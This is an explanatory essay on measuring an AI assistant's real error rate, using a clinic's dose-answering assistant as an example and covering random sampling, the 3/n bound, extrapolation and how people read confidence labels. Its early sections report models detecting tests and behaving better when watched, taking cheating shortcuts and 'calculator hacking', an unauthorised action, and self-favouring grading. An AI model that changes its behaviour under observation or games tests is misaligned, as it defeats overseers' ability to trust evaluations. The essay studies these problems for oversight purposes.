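The first factor is now large for many models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest closed model did better than its older ones. The benchmark measures how well models can tell the difference when asked, but a model may never use this ability during a test. The results also depend on the choice of records, because every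 model found conversations written by one Claude model more lifelike than the rest.

Developers have begun to check whether models recognise tests and whether this affects their behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model's silence is no evidence that it hasn't noticed a test, so counting mentions isn't enough. Anthropic therefore examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its behavioural tests. In 43% of the records, a judge found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

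These numbers come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a good objection because an overseer who knows only the first factor in the formula can't correct a test score.

A small experiment suggests that the second factor can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs on a task that invited cheating. With one added line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

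An overseer can't assume that the true success rate lies on a particular side of a test score. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes benchmark scores as "optimistic upper bounds" on safety if models detect tests and change their behaviour in response. But a model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nothing real is at stake. Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.1 found cases where the model appeared to regard its surroundings as fake and still took an unauthorised action. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that artificially changed models' awareness of being tested. The effects on safety-related behaviour varied in both size and direction.

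### An independent check on real questions

The clinic can avoid most of these problems by measuring the rate itself:

1. Before seeing any results, it writes down the class (for example, dose questions from its own nurses), the version and settings of the assistant, and what counts as a right answer.
2. The assistant answers real questions, and the clinic then draws some of the answers by lot.
3. A pharmacist who sees neither the assistant's confidence nor its name grades them.
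4. The clinic counts every answer it drew.

Fixing the reference class in advance prevents anyone from later choosing one that makes the success rate look better. If the overseer draws the sample after the assistant has answered, nothing in a question can mark it as a test, so the checked answers should be like the unchecked ones. Hiding the source of the answers from the grader protects against bias. This matters if the grader is another AI system, because Mythos 5.1 graded records of bad behaviour slightly more leniently when told that Claude had produced them. The difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, but an overseer who relies on very low error rates still has to account for a bias of that size.

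During the check, wrong doses could reach patients before anyone grades them, so the clinic might begin with a trial period in which a pharmacist also answers every question and the nurses use only the pharmacist's dose. If the assistant behaves better because any answer might be graded, its record may also not hold after the clinic stops checking.

Software engineers use the term *operational profile* for what a program's users do with it and how often they do each thing. A failure rate from testing predicts the failure rate in use only if the test inputs follow this profile. A random sample of real use follows the profile without anyone having to write it down.

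Before releasing a model, a developer can't sample its real use, but can test it on conversations users had with the previous model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and everything after it, and had the new model write that reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools, and compared the rates with those after release. Models suspected a test about as rarely in the simulated conversations as in real ones.

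Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. When a rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking", which was 21 times as common as predicted (35 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 1.7).

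Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. So the borrowed questions were a reasonable profile, and reproducing the conditions in which the model answers them was harder. The sample left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so its rates may not apply to a clinic that uploads patient records.

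### How many answers to check

Suppose the pharmacist checks n randomly drawn answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is e and the answers are independent, the chance of this is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

1. Set (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05.
2. Take logarithms: n × ln(1 − e) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. For a small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so e ≈ 3/n.

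The clinic needs about 3,000 checked answers with no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. If it finds one error, it needs about 4,700, and if it finds two, about 6,300.

A good assistant can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is exactly 0.1%, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 answers without an error. To have a 90% chance, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 28,000.

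The limit also applies only to the class that the clinic sampled. If dose questions make up 4% of all questions, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 120 of them, and finding no errors in those 120 answers gives a limit of 2.5% for dose questions. The limit also assumes that the grader notices every error. If the pharmacist catches only a share s of them, the limit becomes 3/(sn), so a pharmacist who misses half the errors doubles the overall limit to 0.2%.

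The number of tests needed soon becomes impractical as a behaviour gets rarer. Anthropic's main behavioural test of Mythos 5.1 consisted of about 4,100 investigations. Even if these had been independent random samples of use, which they weren't, a behaviour that never appeared could still occur in up to 1 in 1,400 uses. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise, and calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural testing.

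The engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached the same conclusion about aircraft software in 1993. They considered systems that may fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of several separately written programs run together, because this assumes that the programs fail independently, which nobody can confirm at such low rates. The same objection applies to multiplying the failure rates of several AI models run side by side, since different models often fail on the same question.

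In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described how little a clean record promises. If every error rate is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next n answers will also be free of errors, after n without one, is

(n + 1) / (2n + 1),

which is about one half. After 3,000 right doses, the clinic should expect even odds of at least one wrong dose in the next 3,000. Someone who is much more confident than that must be relying on other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works. A clinic could get some evidence of this kind by adding a simple program that blocks any dose above the handbook's maximum, because it can verify that rule directly instead of estimating it from a record.

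### Questions that nobody can grade yet

As the share of errors that the grader catches approaches zero, the limit of 3/(sn) grows until it no longer constrains the error rate. For some questions put to an assistant, the grader can catch almost no errors. For example, no handbook gives the right dose for a newborn with a rare disease who takes four other drugs, and the pharmacist may not be able to tell a good answer from a plausible one.

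Without further assumptions, the graded questions put only wide limits on the assistant's overall success rate. If 20% of questions are ungradable and the assistant gets 90% of the others right, its overall rate could be anywhere from 72%, if it fails every ungradable question, to 92%, if it gets them all right. Narrowing that range requires extrapolating from easier questions.

Success often falls gradually as questions get harder, which is a reason to extrapolate. Suppose the assistant gets 95%, 90% and 80% of questions right on three increasing levels of difficulty, and the next level can't be graded. A straight line fitted to the percentages predicts 73% there, and a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the odds predicts 65%. The clinic can test its method by hiding the results for the hardest gradable level and predicting them from the easier ones. It can also look for questions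 that become gradable later, such as when a blood test shows whether the dose was right. Some problems, such as finding formal proofs, are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check.

The argument against extrapolating past the limit of what people can grade is that crossing it changes more than the difficulty. Correctly predicting the third level from the first two shows only that the trend continues among questions whose errors people can see. Past that limit, a convincing wrong answer earns as much approval as a right one, so there is no reason to expect a system trained on approval to follow the trend. Højmark and colleagues expect approval-seeking systems to fail in these conditions, when oversight is absent or flawed.

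When answers can't be graded, a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute. Yax and colleagues found that on questions far from those a model was trained on, its confidence tends to track the consistency of its answers more than their accuracy. Confidence can still be useful for ranking questions. An overseer can therefore reasonably use it to decide which ungradable answers need a second opinion, but has much less reason to believe the percentage itself.

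The case for extrapolating is stronger for some kinds of error than for others. If the assistant fails on hard questions because it lacks knowledge, a trend from easier questions is informative. If it may be shaping its answers for the grader, the trend could fail to hold where the overseer most needs it. An operator who publishes an extrapolated rate should label it as extrapolated and keep it separate from the graded record.

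### What people do with a stated percentage

An accurate percentage helps only if people understand it and act on it. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) studied confidence labels on chatbot answers. Some users took the label to mean the probability that the answer was correct, while others thought it meant that sources agreed or that the AI had already verified its answer. In effect, they used different reference classes for the same number. In the study's experiment, wrong answers labeled high-confidence reduced trust more than correct answers labeled low-confidence.

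People also feel surer of their own decisions when an AI expresses high confidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants rated their confidence about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Adding an explanation from the AI made no difference to these ratings.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether information about an AI's reliability leads to better decisions. In their first study, 27 people solved visual puzzles after learning that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They got 37% right on their own and 50% after seeing the AI's answer. Copying the AI every time would have gotten them about 76% if its past rate had held. Adding an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged but made people more confident.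 The surer people were of their first answer, the less likely they were to switch to the AI's.

Two further studies compared ways of presenting the AI's answer, with 20 people in each group. Everyone saw ten questions, chosen so that the AI was right on six. *Error recovery* is the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the right one.

| Task and information shown with the answer | Agreed with right AI answers | Error recovery | Overall accuracy |
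|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, probability for each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles, written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | Between 53.5% and 60.5% |
| Law-school logic questions, probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Law-school logic questions, written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors as people who saw an explanation. But the overall comparison of recovery rates among the four groups with AI help fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The probabilities and explanations also came from different AI models, which may account for part of the difference.

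On the logic questions the result was reversed, and this time the difference in accuracy was clear. People who saw probabilities got only 47% right, worse than the 60% they would have got by copying the AI, because they rejected many of its right answers. A clinic therefore can't assume that showing nurses a well-calibrated percentage will reduce wrong doses. It should count the errors nurses make with the assistant's help as well as the assistant's own.

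People also need feedback to correct a percentage that is regularly too high or too low. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes people doing this gradually, by comparing the AI's stated confidence with its results over many interactions. A nurse who rarely learns whether a dose was right has little chance to make that comparison.

A fixed rule may use the percentages better than people do. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy on the visual puzzles would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the AI's answer had stood whenever its top probability was well ahead of the next, and the person's answer had stood otherwise. They did this afterwards with the same participants' answers, so the gain may not hold for new data. A clinic could apply a similar rule by sending a dose to a pharmacist whenever the assistant's two most likely doses are close in probability, but it would have to set the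 threshold on its own graded dose questions.
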